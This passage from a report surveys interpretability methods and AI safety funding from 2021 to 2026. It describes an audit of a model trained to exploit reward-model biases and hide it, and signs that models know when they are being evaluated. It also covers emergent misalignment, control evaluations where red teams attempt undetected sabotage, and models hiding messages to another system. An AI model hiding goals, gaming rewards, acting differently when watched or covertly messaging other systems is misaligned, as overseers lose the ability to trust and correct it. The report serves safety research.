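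Anthropic researchers later gave the task to AI agents. An agent with an SAE could find the hidden goal if the SAE had been trained on the same suspicious documents, but failed otherwise. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with an SAE trained only on general text. The agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained on text about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases in the systems that score AI models' answers during training, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. The model had then learned to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it did so.

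An investigating agent succeeded if it established that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited known biases. SAEs did not reliably improve the agent's success rate under any of the conditions tested. They had a unit for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the habits. Anthropic was still using SAEs in its audits when it published this result, which was at least as discouraging as the ones that led DeepMind to change its priorities.

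### Explanations in sentences

Kantamneni had been a lead author of the study that found no advantage for SAEs on 113 datasets. At Anthropic he helped to lead the work on natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which did better on the audit. An NLA has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation h and writes a short text z about it. The second reads only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training makes the squared error as small as possible:

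L = ‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

Researchers report how much of the variation in the activations the text preserves:

FVE = 1 − (average L) ÷ V

where V is the average squared distance between an activation and the mean of all activations. If V were 10 and the average error 3, the FVE would be 0.7. The NLAs in the paper reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. In early runs, the text sometimes became garbled while the score went up. The researchers therefore first train both parts on ordinary summaries of text, and penalise the writer for moving too far from its starting point.

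FVE is a reconstruction score, the kind of measure DeepMind regretted relying on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked it against five tasks with known answers and found explanations became more informative as the score rose, although on one task accuracy rose only from 83% to 86%. The explanations' writing got worse during training, and the rate of false claims about the text stayed about the same. The researchers advise people to look for themes that recur over several words and to distrust specific details. They also check important findings by other means, including SAE units and attribution graphs.

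In the hidden-goal test, agents with an NLA succeeded even without access to the model's training data. The NLA had an advantage over the SAE because it started as a copy of the model under investigation and could draw on what that model already knew about the invented study, whereas the SAE had to learn everything from general text. The result also depended on the layer, since an NLA trained on a later layer found the individual biases but not the idea behind them.

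NLAs also helped researchers study evaluation awareness, for which DeepMind had preferred a steering vector. On 10 of 16 tests of Opus 4.6, more than 5% of the transcripts had NLA explanations suggesting that the model thought it was being evaluated. On seven of those ten tests, the model never mentioned this. No one can observe what the model believed, so the researchers tested whether the measure moved in the expected direction. It generally fell when they rewrote the test questions to sound more realistic. It also fell when they subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, which they had made by comparing two prompts, much as in the Sonnet 4.5 audit.

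Anthropic continued to work on SAEs after it had NLAs. In June 2026, a contribution to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) described SAEs as a valuable tool for studying safety-related behaviour, but unwieldy on long transcripts. If 50 units are active on each of 500 words, a researcher has 25,000 values to read. The contributors averaged the activations over a whole reply and trained an SAE on the averages, which would leave 50 values in this example. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the two kinds of SAE, it chose the averaged version as the better description of a reply 77% of the time. The averaged version was less accurate at identifying the right reply out of ten (74% against 95%), because it loses details such as particular phrases.

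Anthropic's newest work moves further from listing individual units. In July 2026, its researchers argued in a paper that Claude has a small set of representations it can report on and reason with, on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing, according to a summary relayed by RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*.

### OpenAI: persona features and sparse networks

OpenAI's best-known use of SAEs after March 2025 was exploratory. Other researchers had found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code could start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, a problem called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (June 2025), OpenAI researchers used an SAE to compare GPT-4o before and after this kind of fine-tuning. They looked for units that had become more active, then steered the model with each one to see which affected its behaviour.

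The most important unit, called the "toxic persona" feature, was active on text by or about morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model give malicious answers, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned model behave better. Its activity could also help predict whether a model would become misaligned. The researchers used an SAE to explain what had gone wrong, but they did not need one to fix it, because fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour. Comparing two versions of a model, as this work did, was also one of the directions the DeepMind team had chosen in March.

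In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (November 2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of a network's weights to be zero during training, so that each unit had only a few connections and there was less to untangle. SAEs, by contrast, try to untangle a network after training. Gao and colleagues then removed every part of the network that a simple task did not need. One task was to close quoted text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The remaining circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks of similar ability, and people could follow many of the steps.

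These sparse networks are small and need far more computing power than ordinary networks of the same ability. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, whereas leading models have many billions of weights. Google DeepMind acknowledged progress on networks designed to be interpretable but saw no sign that they would become efficient enough for the most capable models. OpenAI's researchers have tried to use sparse networks to explain ordinary ones and have preliminary results. Dan Mossing, a co-author of both OpenAI papers, was also an author of Anthropic's NLA paper by May 2026.

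### Goodfire and parameter decomposition

Goodfire's early products used SAEs to let customers find and adjust units in openly available models. Its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, had defended unsupervised learning in the argument over DeepMind's test. With the Japanese company Rakuten, Goodfire used probes on SAE units to detect personal information in messages. Google DeepMind cited this as an interesting exception to its own findings because the SAE probes seemed to do better than the alternatives overall, though not when all the data were in English.

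Goodfire also took up parameter decomposition, which researchers at Apollo Research had introduced in January 2025. Some of them then moved to Goodfire and published a more practical version, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, that June. This method splits each table of weights W in a network into simple pieces that add up to the original:

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

For a given input, it also estimates how important each piece is, on a scale from 0 to 1. A piece with an importance of 0 should not affect the network's output, so training repeatedly multiplies it by a random number between 0 and 1 and checks that the output stays the same. A piece with an importance of 1 is never scaled down. Training also pushes most pieces toward low importance, so that only a few are needed for any one input.

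An SAE can leave out part of an activation, as DeepMind found when its probes did worse on reconstructed data. The pieces of a parameter decomposition must add up to the network's weights, so the method leaves none of the weights out, though people may still be unable to understand some of the pieces. The 2025 paper tested the method mostly on toy models whose correct decomposition the researchers already knew. This makes it hard to compare with SAEs, which researchers had by then been using on commercial models for more than a year.

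### Evidence and aims

These laboratories agree about the evidence more than their choices suggest. Much of the difference comes from what they want interpretability for.

| Aim | Typical question | Methods in use by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and control | Is a known property present, and can we change it? | Linear probes, steering vectors |
| Exploration | What is the model doing that nobody thought to check? | SAEs, attribution graphs, NLAs |
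| Exact reverse-engineering | Which parts produce a behaviour, with nothing left out? | Weight-sparse networks, parameter decomposition |

There is little dispute that other methods work better than sparse autoencoders when the concept is already known. Anthropic's auditors, for example, used differences in a model's activations between prompts to steer known concepts. Goodfire's work on personal information is a partial exception.

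DeepMind thinks SAEs are powerful for exploration, and OpenAI's persona feature supports that view, but Anthropic's agents got no reliable help from them. The toxic persona in OpenAI's test is a broad concept that appears often in ordinary text, so an SAE has many chances to learn it. The bias in Anthropic's test was described only in an invented study and is much rarer. If this difference explains the results, SAEs may miss the unusual goals that an auditor most wants to find.

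The laboratories' real disagreement is about exact reverse-engineering, and mostly about what future research will achieve. DeepMind found that larger SAEs kept picking up concepts that smaller ones had left in the reconstruction error, and it saw no sign of the error going away. The work on sparse networks and parameter decomposition is compatible with that finding, since both methods try to avoid the error altogether. About four days after DeepMind's December post, Gao published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defending the aim of fully understanding how networks work. DeepMind's team did not rule out success with more time, and said it wanted ambitious work to continue as one of several bets.

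Google DeepMind and Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic also differ over how to judge progress. Google DeepMind wants even the most ambitious methods judged by their results on practical tasks. Lindsey, whose team did the work on Sonnet 4.5, told the DeepMind researchers that he finds such tasks useful for checking an idea at the end but not especially helpful along the way. His team prefers to take a puzzling behaviour and try everything on it until they understand it.

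DeepMind advises researchers to start with the simplest method, but adds that what counts as simple depends on the tools they have, and that anyone with trained cross-layer transcoders should use attribution graphs as a standard tool. Anthropic has these transcoders for its own models, so its auditors can look at a graph with little extra work. Most outside researchers would first have to train the transcoders, but Gemma Scope 2 provides some they can download.

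## What philanthropic and public funders paid for, 2021 to 2026

Funders depend on other people's applications, so they change direction mainly by changing what they ask for, whereas a company can change a research team's priorities directly, as Google DeepMind did with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Funders date their calls for proposals and often explain them, so readers can check whether a change followed from a negative result.

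Open Philanthropy was probably the world's largest funder of AI safety in 2023, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (last updated in January 2025). Open Philanthropy published broad calls for technical research in October 2021 and February 2025. In the second, it cited the failures of particular methods and set conditions based on them. Most other changes in funding had different causes, including new research ideas and a bankruptcy.

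### Four research directions in 2021

In its 2021 call, Open Philanthropy invited alignment proposals that worked with deep learning, the kind of machine learning that uses large neural networks. It offered up to $1 million per project for at most two years, with a deadline of 10 January 2022. Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal explained the thinking behind the call. They expected developers to train powerful systems on human judgements of their behaviour, and saw four ways this could go wrong:

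- The behaviour is too complicated for people to judge.
- The system learns to deceive the people who judge it.
- The system behaves well in training, but in new situations it competently pursues the wrong goal.
- The system behaves well in training on purpose, so that people will deploy it.

The four research directions followed from this list. One was to measure and forecast these risks. Another was to improve human feedback on tasks that people find hard to judge, which is also the purpose of debate. Ajeya Cotra co-wrote the document on this direction, according to the call's index, *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (abergal, 2021). A question of hers later led Redwood Research to its work on control. The third direction was interpretability, where Open Philanthropy was particularly interested in scaling existing methods to larger models. The fourth was "truthful and honest AI",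 meaning systems that avoid saying false things (truthful) and accurately report what they believe (honest).

Beckstead and Bergal based their call for proposals on problems they expected in future systems, and did not present it as a response to a failed method. Applicants had to describe what the world would learn if their project succeeded, but the instructions did not ask them to compare their method with a simpler one.

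Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) puts the total awarded at $16,604,737 and names 24 recipients:

| Direction | Recipients named | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful and honest AI | 8 | Dan Klein (Berkeley), He He (New York University) |
| Human feedback | 7 | Samuel Bowman (New York University), Yoav Artzi (Cornell) |
| Interpretability | 6 | David Bau (Northeastern), Roger Grosse (Toronto) |
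| Measuring and forecasting risks | 2 | Michael Wellman (Michigan), David McAllester (Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago) |
| Other | 1 | Chelsea Finn (Stanford) |

Two of these researchers soon published important results on the methods in question. Bowman co-wrote the two 2022 studies in which debate did not help readers, and Klein co-wrote the paper that introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS) in December of that year. The grant record does not link the money to particular papers, so it is not evidence that Open Philanthropy paid for any of them.

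An earlier version of the record, Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022), gives a total of $14,459,002, about $2.1 million less than the later version. It lists four people without an institution, including Monte MacDiarmid, who later tested probes on backdoored models at Anthropic. The later version omits those four and adds four academics. Both versions give the award date as April 2022, so some of the money listed under that date may have been decided on much later.

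### A prize for ideas about latent knowledge

Early in 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tried a cheaper way to direct other people's effort, a contest for ways to train a model to report what it knows. ARC had described this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. For every strategy ARC had thought of, its researchers could describe a case in which the model would give a bad answer instead of reporting what it knew. ARC cited these counterexamples, a kind of negative result, as a reason to bring more people to the problem.

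The Alignment Research Center's (ARC) *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered at least $5,000 for an entry that survived every counterexample ARC had published, even if it did not solve the problem. An idea that ARC had not considered, and that looked promising or took a new insight to defeat, could earn $50,000.

One winning proposal, by Sam Marks, was to penalise a model whose answers change a lot when its activations change only a little. Suppose a thief steals a diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond still in place. Over ten attempts the screen goes up faster each time, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames and the camera misses it. A model whose answers describe what is really happening will give nearly the same answer about the ninth and tenth attempts. A model whose answers describe what a person watching the footage would believe will suddenly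 switch from "stolen" to "safe". ARC's counterexample was a model that stores information as something like sentences. Adding "not" changes a sentence only a little but greatly changes the world it describes, so the penalty could fall on the honest model.

ARC received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*. The 32 prizes averaged about $7,800, and nobody won $50,000. ARC was pleased with the number and quality of the entries, but most of them explored approaches it had already considered. More than half of the winning entries it listed by name rewarded a model for giving answers that were useful to a second AI system. ARC answered these too, arguing that a model could hide messages to the second system in its choice of true-looking details.

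The contest therefore produced few new directions, but ARC had also said that a major purpose was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. It did better by that measure. Marks went on to study how models represent truth, Hoagy Cunningham led one of the papers that started work on SAEs, and Vikrant Varma co-led the Google DeepMind paper against CCS. They might have done this work without the contest. The prizes cost less than 2% of what Open Philanthropy awarded under its 2021 call.

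### The loss of the FTX Future Fund

A much larger funder, the Future Fund, launched in February 2022 and was gone by the end of the year. It was a philanthropic fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Fortune (2022) reported that it planned to give at least $100 million in its first year and possibly as much as $1 billion. By 1 September it said it had awarded $160 million across all its causes. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that about $32 million of its grants from February to August went to AI safety. These included $5 million to Ought for Elicit, a research assistant, and $1.5 million to Lionel Levine at Cornell University for alignment theory.

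FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022) reported that the fund's staff had resigned and that the fund would not honour many of its committed grants. The bankruptcy process could also require recipients to return recent grants. The estimate of $32 million may therefore overstate what recipients were able to spend.

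Findings about alignment research played no part in the collapse, so a fall in grants after 2022 may mean only that a donor had disappeared. This matters to anyone who uses grant records to date a loss of confidence in a method.

Among the few remaining funders, Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (backed mainly by the investor Jaan Tallinn) about $30 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund about $4 million. The overview also estimated that Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture together spent $32 million a year on their own safety teams, with a plausible range of $19 million to $54 million. This estimate multiplied guesses at the size of each team by about twice the typical salary.

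The field had so few funders that a change of mind at one could affect much of it. Open Philanthropy's median grant for AI safety was about $257,000, but its average was $1.67 million because a few grants were very large. In 2023 it gave EleutherAI $2.6 million for interpretability research, one of its larger grants that year. The grant is dated November, a month before the DeepMind paper on CCS. The EleutherAI team had spent the spring trying to improve that method.

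### OpenAI's grants of December 2023

On 14 December 2023, OpenAI announced $10 million in grants in partnership with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. According to OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, academic laboratories, non-profits and individuals could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half for living costs and half for computing and research. Applicants did not need experience in alignment.

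OpenAI's reason was that companies were using human feedback to make their systems safe, and it expected that people would be unable to give useful feedback on a superhuman system's work, such as a million lines of complicated code. The first direction it named was weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a model learns from a weaker model's labels. OpenAI published its first paper on this subject the same week, so the call promoted a research opportunity that the company had just opened up.

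Collin Burns, who had led the work on CCS, helped write the call. In a talk a few days earlier, he had mentioned more than $2 million in prizes. According to a note on the transcript of Burns (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, OpenAI moved this money into the grants and dropped the prizes.

OpenAI also asked whether interpretability could produce an "AI lie detector". The call covered lie detectors in general, so supervised probes were as eligible as CCS. Farquhar and colleagues published their proof against CCS the day after the announcement, so the call cannot have been a response to the published paper.

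The University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024) gives an acceptance rate below 2% for the grants. The university published this in November 2024, when outside researchers were working with the programme's money. OpenAI had disbanded the programme's parent team, Superalignment, six months earlier.

### Money for evaluations

Several funders also paid for evaluations, which test what a model can do and whether it behaves safely. In October 2023, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced a $10 million fund, mainly for new evaluations and red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. The forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a later group of recipients, chosen from more than 100 proposals. The forum wanted independent, standardised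 evaluations, which companies need when they are about to release a model. It did not attribute this need to disappointment with any other research.

Philanthropists also funded evaluations. In 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $882,000 to Apollo Research and $325,000 to the evaluations team at ARC. Open Philanthropy opened a separate call for better evaluations of models' capabilities shortly before its main 2025 call. In the main call, it also pointed applicants to a bounty programme for new evaluations at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and a safety benchmark competition at the Center for AI Safety.

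These programmes make it plausible that funding leaned towards evaluations in 2024, but they do not measure the split between subjects. The overview of AI safety funding covers grants up to the end of that year and sorts them by funder, not by subject. A grant to an organisation such as Apollo can pay for both interpretability and testing, so even a full list of grants would leave part of the split uncertain.

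### Open Philanthropy's call of February 2025

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) was much larger than its 2021 call. The funder expected to spend about $40 million over five months, and more if the applications were good enough. Typical grants would range from $50,000 to $5 million and could pay for anything from computing credits to a new research organisation. Applicants first sent a 300-word summary, due by 15 April.

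The call covered 21 research areas. Open Philanthropy starred the areas it was especially eager to fund and put a dagger on those for which it would set a high bar. It advised applicants with more than one idea to choose an area without a dagger.

| Group of areas | Areas | Starred | With a dagger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour in language models | 5 | 2 | 0 |
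| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Transparency, which includes interpretability, was the largest group but had only one star. Open Philanthropy warned that the list favoured subjects its own grant evaluators knew well, so it should not be read as a ranking of what mattered most. The stars do not show how much money each area eventually received, and the $40 million was forecast spending, not a total of grants made.

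### Interpretability against simpler methods

The only starred area in the transparency group was "applications of white-box techniques". White-box techniques use a model's activations or weights, whereas black-box techniques use only its inputs and outputs. Open Philanthropy said it wanted more applications because people had found few cases where interpretability beat black-box methods.

A longer guide, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), made this a condition by requiring every project in this area to compare the strongest available methods of both kinds. The condition was based partly on a result from Durmus and colleagues, who had adjusted SAE units to reduce a model's bias and done no better than with a well-written prompt. The guide suggested looking for situations where prompting was likely to fail, such as when a model keeps concealing something after being told to be open. It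 also asked applicants to specify in advance what data and access each method could use, which makes it harder to give the favoured method an advantage.

Open Philanthropy pointed out that combining white-box and black-box methods might work better than using either alone. Suppose a monitor that reads a model's output catches 80 of 100 bad actions and a probe catches only 60. If the probe's 60 include 10 of the 20 that the monitor misses, the two together catch 90. A researcher who compared only their separate totals would discard a useful probe.

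Open Philanthropy expected the interpretability methods of the time to fail at many of the proposed uses, and said it would welcome projects that explained why. A grantee could therefore do what the funder had asked with a negative result.

Open Philanthropy listed probes as a separate research area, without a star. It knew of no case where they had proved useful for realistic oversight, and it again required strong baselines. A team with plenty of labelled examples should compare its probe with a model fine-tuned to do the same job, while a prompted model might be the right comparison for a team with few. Despite the failure of CCS, the funder was still especially interested in detecting falsehoods, and it cited both the original CCS paper and the Farquhar paper as work on the subject.

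### The rules for work on sparse autoencoders

Another area was the search for "features", the variables a network uses in its calculations. Open Philanthropy called sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and their descendants "a significant breakthrough" but listed problems with them. Some features might not be simple directions in the activations. The errors in SAEs' reconstructions seemed to matter and to persist. SAE units did not always have a single meaning, and they could miss the most basic features.

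To be eligible, applicants had to state which blind spot or limitation of this family of methods they intended to tackle. Open Philanthropy also preferred projects that avoided "hill-climbing metrics", or making small changes to an existing method to raise its score on an established measure. A thoughtful modification of an SAE could still get funding, but other things being equal, a proposal was more likely to succeed if it departed substantially from existing techniques. The stated aim was to avoid concentrating too much effort on a small part of the field.

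Open Philanthropy also wanted applicants to test new methods on SAEBench, an existing set of measures for SAEs, where appropriate, which was in some tension with this advice. Researchers can use a benchmark to check whether a new idea works, but if they start from the benchmark, they may improve the score without achieving anything else.

As alternatives, the guide suggested looking for features that an SAE would miss because they are not straight directions, or because they are active most of the time and SAEs penalise activity. It also suggested decomposing a model's weights instead of its activations, an approach that Apollo's researchers had published the month before and that Goodfire later took up.

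Open Philanthropy's call came a month before Google DeepMind's announcement on SAEs, which contained similar warnings about overinvestment and small gains in reconstruction. The two documents are not independent judgements, because Open Philanthropy had consulted technical advisers and its guide cites work by Neel Nanda, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Bilal Chughtai, who all worked on these questions at DeepMind. The call is better evidence that many specialists already doubted SAEs than that a funder noticed the problem first.

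### Other failures behind the 2025 call

Open Philanthropy also wrote that adversarial training, the method Redwood had tested with its injury classifier, generalised poorly when applied to language models and made them less capable. It starred a search for alternatives, such as looking for harmful internal activations directly instead of for prompts that cause them. Its guide recommended an argument by Ziegler, the lead author of Redwood's study, that future projects should "change the task so that catastrophes require competence". Redwood's classifier had to catch every description of an injury, however clumsy. Under Ziegler's proposal, a model asked about bombs would fail only if it gave help that could work.

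Open Philanthropy wrote that existing unlearning methods "utterly fail" to remove information from a model. It asked for methods that would prevent even someone with full access to the model's weights from recovering that information, but it did not mark this area with a star.

Open Philanthropy starred research on estimating the probability of very rare misbehaviour. It said it was more excited about improving activation extrapolation than importance sampling, although Wu and Hilton had found importance sampling better. If a model produces a catastrophic answer once in a billion responses, someone who reads a million responses has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeing it. Importance sampling, a black-box technique, deliberately picks inputs that are more likely to cause the bad answer, then corrects the estimate. If it draws such inputs 1,000 times more often than normal, it divides the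 count by 1,000. Activation extrapolation, the white-box alternative, estimates the probability from the pattern of the model's activations. Open Philanthropy preferred it because importance sampling still has to find some examples of the bad behaviour, and for the rarest kinds it may never find any.

Open Philanthropy had no separate area for debate and mentioned it mainly under control evaluations, another starred area, which grew out of Redwood's later work. In a control evaluation, one team designs a procedure for getting useful work out of AI systems, and a second team takes over the systems and tries to commit sabotage without being caught. Open Philanthropy especially wanted to see oversight methods such as debate tested this way. In 2021, debate would have fitted under improving human feedback, but four years later the funder was more interested in whether it could withstand a determined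 attack.

In each of these cases, the funder knew of a damaging result and responded by asking for more research under harder conditions. The daggers instead marked subjects where progress is difficult to measure at all: conceptual work on AI risk, completely new plans for aligning superintelligence, and more transparent model designs. Open Philanthropy explained in the guide that networks designed to be understandable from the start had long attracted more interest than their practical prospects justified, and admitted that it might lack the expertise to recognise a good proposal for one. OpenAI published its weight-sparse networks nine months later. They were too small and costly to show that the funder was wrong, but OpenAI had its own researchers and computing power, so it did not need to meet the funder's standard.

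The two calls differ most in what they asked of interpretability:

| | 2021 call | 2025 call |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $16.6 million awarded | About $40 million planned |
| Usual upper limit for a grant | $1 million | $5 million |
| Research areas | 4 | 21 |
| Favoured interpretability work | Scaling existing methods to larger models | Practical uses, compared with black-box methods |
| Truth and honesty | One of the four directions | A favoured subject for probes |

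### Public money and a larger philanthropic bet

The UK AISI's Alignment Project drew on public, corporate and philanthropic money. Its partners include Microsoft, Renaissance Philanthropy, Australia's AI Safety Institute and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. AISI received applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and funded at most about 7.5% of the applications. If the whole £27 million had gone to the 60 successful projects, the average grant would have been £450,000.

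AISI said the money would remove barriers that had limited alignment research and would let people stress-test ideas at scale. It was responding to a shortage of resources and did not single out a method that had disappointed. AISI supported debate partly by employing Irving and Pfau while they helped write the 2025 safety case. Such support does not appear in a list of grants, and some of it ended when both men left for Resolution.

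Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has since made the largest single commitment among these programmes, a grant of up to $160 million to Resolution. That is four times what it expected to spend on the whole 2025 call. Resolution's stated reason for the grant is to close the gap with the leading AI companies, which is an argument about scale and not about any method's record. In 2025 the funder specified baselines and conditions for 21 areas, but a grant this large to one organisation leaves many of the choices between methods to Resolution's founders.

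## How fast effort moved, measured across the cases

In the cases with usable dates, organisations took between four months and almost three years to act on a damaging result. The lag in the table runs from the first damaging result to the announced decision, or to the first visible change if nobody announced a decision.

| Case | First damaging result | Acceptance by users | Announced decision | Visible change | Lag (months) | Response |
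|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | December 2020 | December 2020 | None | November 2023 | 35 | Redesign |
| MIRI's 2017 programme | None published | December 2020 | December 2020 | January 2024 | Unknown | Exit |
| Redwood's injury classifier | May 2022 | September 2022 | September 2022 | Unclear | 4 | Exit |
| Redwood's interpretability work | Late 2022, unpublished | 2025 | None at the time | Late 2023 | About 12 | Exit |
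| Contrast-consistent search (CCS) | March 2023 | December 2023 | December 2023 | December 2023 | 9 | Exit |
| Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) at Google DeepMind | October 2024 | March 2025 | March 2025 | During 2025 | 5 | Reduction |

MIRI's lag is unknown because MIRI never published the work that disappointed it. It gave up the programme in the same post that reported the failure, but didn't announce policy as its new priority until 37 months later. Redwood was already working on interpretability when it ended the classifier project, so its next interpretability papers don't mark a change of direction. Its exit from interpretability is easier to date. Shlegeris and Greenblatt didn't explain it publicly until 2025, but *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, the 2023 edition of a yearly survey that Arb Research now publishes, already listed about ten people at Redwood as working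 on control.

### One lag with several starting points

For SAEs, the clock starts in October 2024 with the unlearning study by Farrell and colleagues, and stops in March 2025:

12 × (2025 − 2024) + (3 − 10) = 5 months

The measured lag depends on the starting point. If the unlearning study seems too narrow, the lag could instead be counted from the steering benchmark of January 2025, which makes it two months, or from the probing study of February, which makes it one. Counting from the team's own experiment makes it zero. The lag for CCS is just as sensitive to this choice. It would be 12 months instead of nine if counted from Huben's objections of December 2022, and three days if counted from the DeepMind paper.

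The lag for debate is better measured from the 2020 post, the earliest date, because the 2023 protocol dealt with the problem from that post, obfuscated arguments, which the reading experiments did not test. Starting from the first reading experiment, in April 2022, would cut the lag from 35 months to 19. The decision on SAEs rested on several results together, so no single paper is the right place to start, and the lag is better given as "up to five months" than "five months".

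These lags are probably shorter than is typical, because the table includes only organisations that eventually acted on a negative result. A team that carried on as before has no end date, so its lag can't be measured. Anthropic's researchers, for example, were still publishing new work on SAEs in June 2026, 20 months after the unlearning study, though this may not be a delay, since they had uses for SAEs that DeepMind did not.

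### Estimates of how many people work on a method

One team's decision can make little difference to the field. Arb Research's survey gives the most direct estimates of the field's total effort, in full-time equivalents (FTEs). Its 2024 edition is *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*.

| Research area | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | No separate entry | 10–50 | 50–100 |
| Latent knowledge | No figure | 1–10, at ARC only | 20–40 |
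| Debate | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | No separate entry | 10–50 | 2–20 |

In 2023, the survey counted people working on SAEs under a broader heading for reverse-engineering models, which had about 80 FTEs. It listed CCS under activation engineering, which covers methods that intervene on a model's activations. That heading appeared twice with the same papers, once with about 15 FTEs and once with about 20. The entries don't show how many of these people worked on CCS. The survey has never included a figure for debate, so it can't show whether effort on debate fell after 2020 or recovered after 2023.

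At face value, work on SAEs grew in the year of the negative results. The ranges are so wide, though, that the true change could be anything from none at all (50 people in both years) to a tenfold increase (from 10 to 100). The field was also growing by around 20% a year. If 50 people worked on SAEs in both years, the share of the field working on them fell by about a sixth:

1 − 1/1.2 ≈ 0.17

The figures are compatible with either a rush into SAEs or a modest retreat from them, but they make it unlikely that the field as a whole abandoned SAEs when DeepMind's team cut back.

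The reviewers say these numbers are rough. They spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and about two hours in 2025, and used only public information in both years. In a comment under *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, Alex Altair, who runs a small research group, corrected the review's estimate of the group's size from "1-10" to 2. A group that small could grow to five times its size and still be listed as "1-10".

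Changes of heading also make the counts hard to compare across years. In 2023, the entry that included lie classifiers had about 20 FTEs. The entry with the same name had 1 to 10 in 2024, and a new 2025 entry for lie and deception detectors had 10 to 50. The numbers probably changed because the reviewers drew the boundaries differently each year, not because interest in catching lies collapsed and recovered. They warned in 2023 that the field had no common knowledge of "what is abandoned and why, what is renamed".

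The headings also make it hard to see where DeepMind's interpretability researchers went. The survey's web entry for their new approach, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), lists an estimated 30 to 60 FTEs and three papers. Arb Research gives the same range and the same ten names for "other interpretability", a heading for work that fits nowhere else. The ten include Anthropic's chief executive and the philosopher David Chalmers, neither of whom is likely to work full-time on lightweight interpretability tools. The estimate would mean 10 to 20 FTEs per listed paper, compared with one or two for SAEs, which have 44 papers.

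### Papers, grants and job adverts

Counting papers gives a measure of effort without guessing how people spent their time. The survey's 2024 entry for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) lists 17 outputs, and its 2025 entry lists 44. Some of the increase is due to a more thorough search in 2025, when the reviewers went through every alignment paper on arXiv, the website where researchers post papers before peer review.

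Papers that criticise a method also add to its count. The 44 outputs include *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* and *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*. In the first year after a negative result, a count may rise because other researchers are checking that result. Publication delay can also inflate the count. The Matryoshka SAE appears among the outputs for 2024 and again, as a paper, among those for 2025. Treating each appearance as new work would count the same idea twice and suggest continued effort in 2025 from people who had perhaps finished in 2024.

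Debate papers are even harder to sort by method. Arb Research lists the safety case based on debate under three headings, so adding up the lists would count it three times. A search for the word "debate" would also find *RedDebate*, a paper on red-teaming that Arb Research files elsewhere. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) reviewed the literature to find out what safety research Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were doing. Such a review misses research the companies don't publish, and it would also have missed most of what MIRI did after 2018 and most of Redwood's interpretability work.

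The survey listed ten people under SAEs in 2024, including Neel Nanda, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Arthur Conmy of DeepMind. Only one of the ten, Leo Gao of OpenAI, was among the nine people listed there in 2025. The 2025 edition lists Nanda under model diffing and lie detectors, which both fit the directions his team had chosen in March. He seems to have moved to other work, and a change in who was working on SAEs would explain how DeepMind could withdraw while the total held steady or grew.

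Even so, these names are only examples. Nanda and two others who disappeared from the SAE entry still co-wrote papers in its 2025 list. An entry can also keep naming people after they move to other work. Collin Burns and Paul Christiano appear under latent knowledge in 2025, long after Burns had turned to weak-to-strong generalisation. Co-authorship doesn't show how anyone divided their time. Tracking names also works best for well-known people, since a student who tries a technique for six months and gives up may never publish anything about it.

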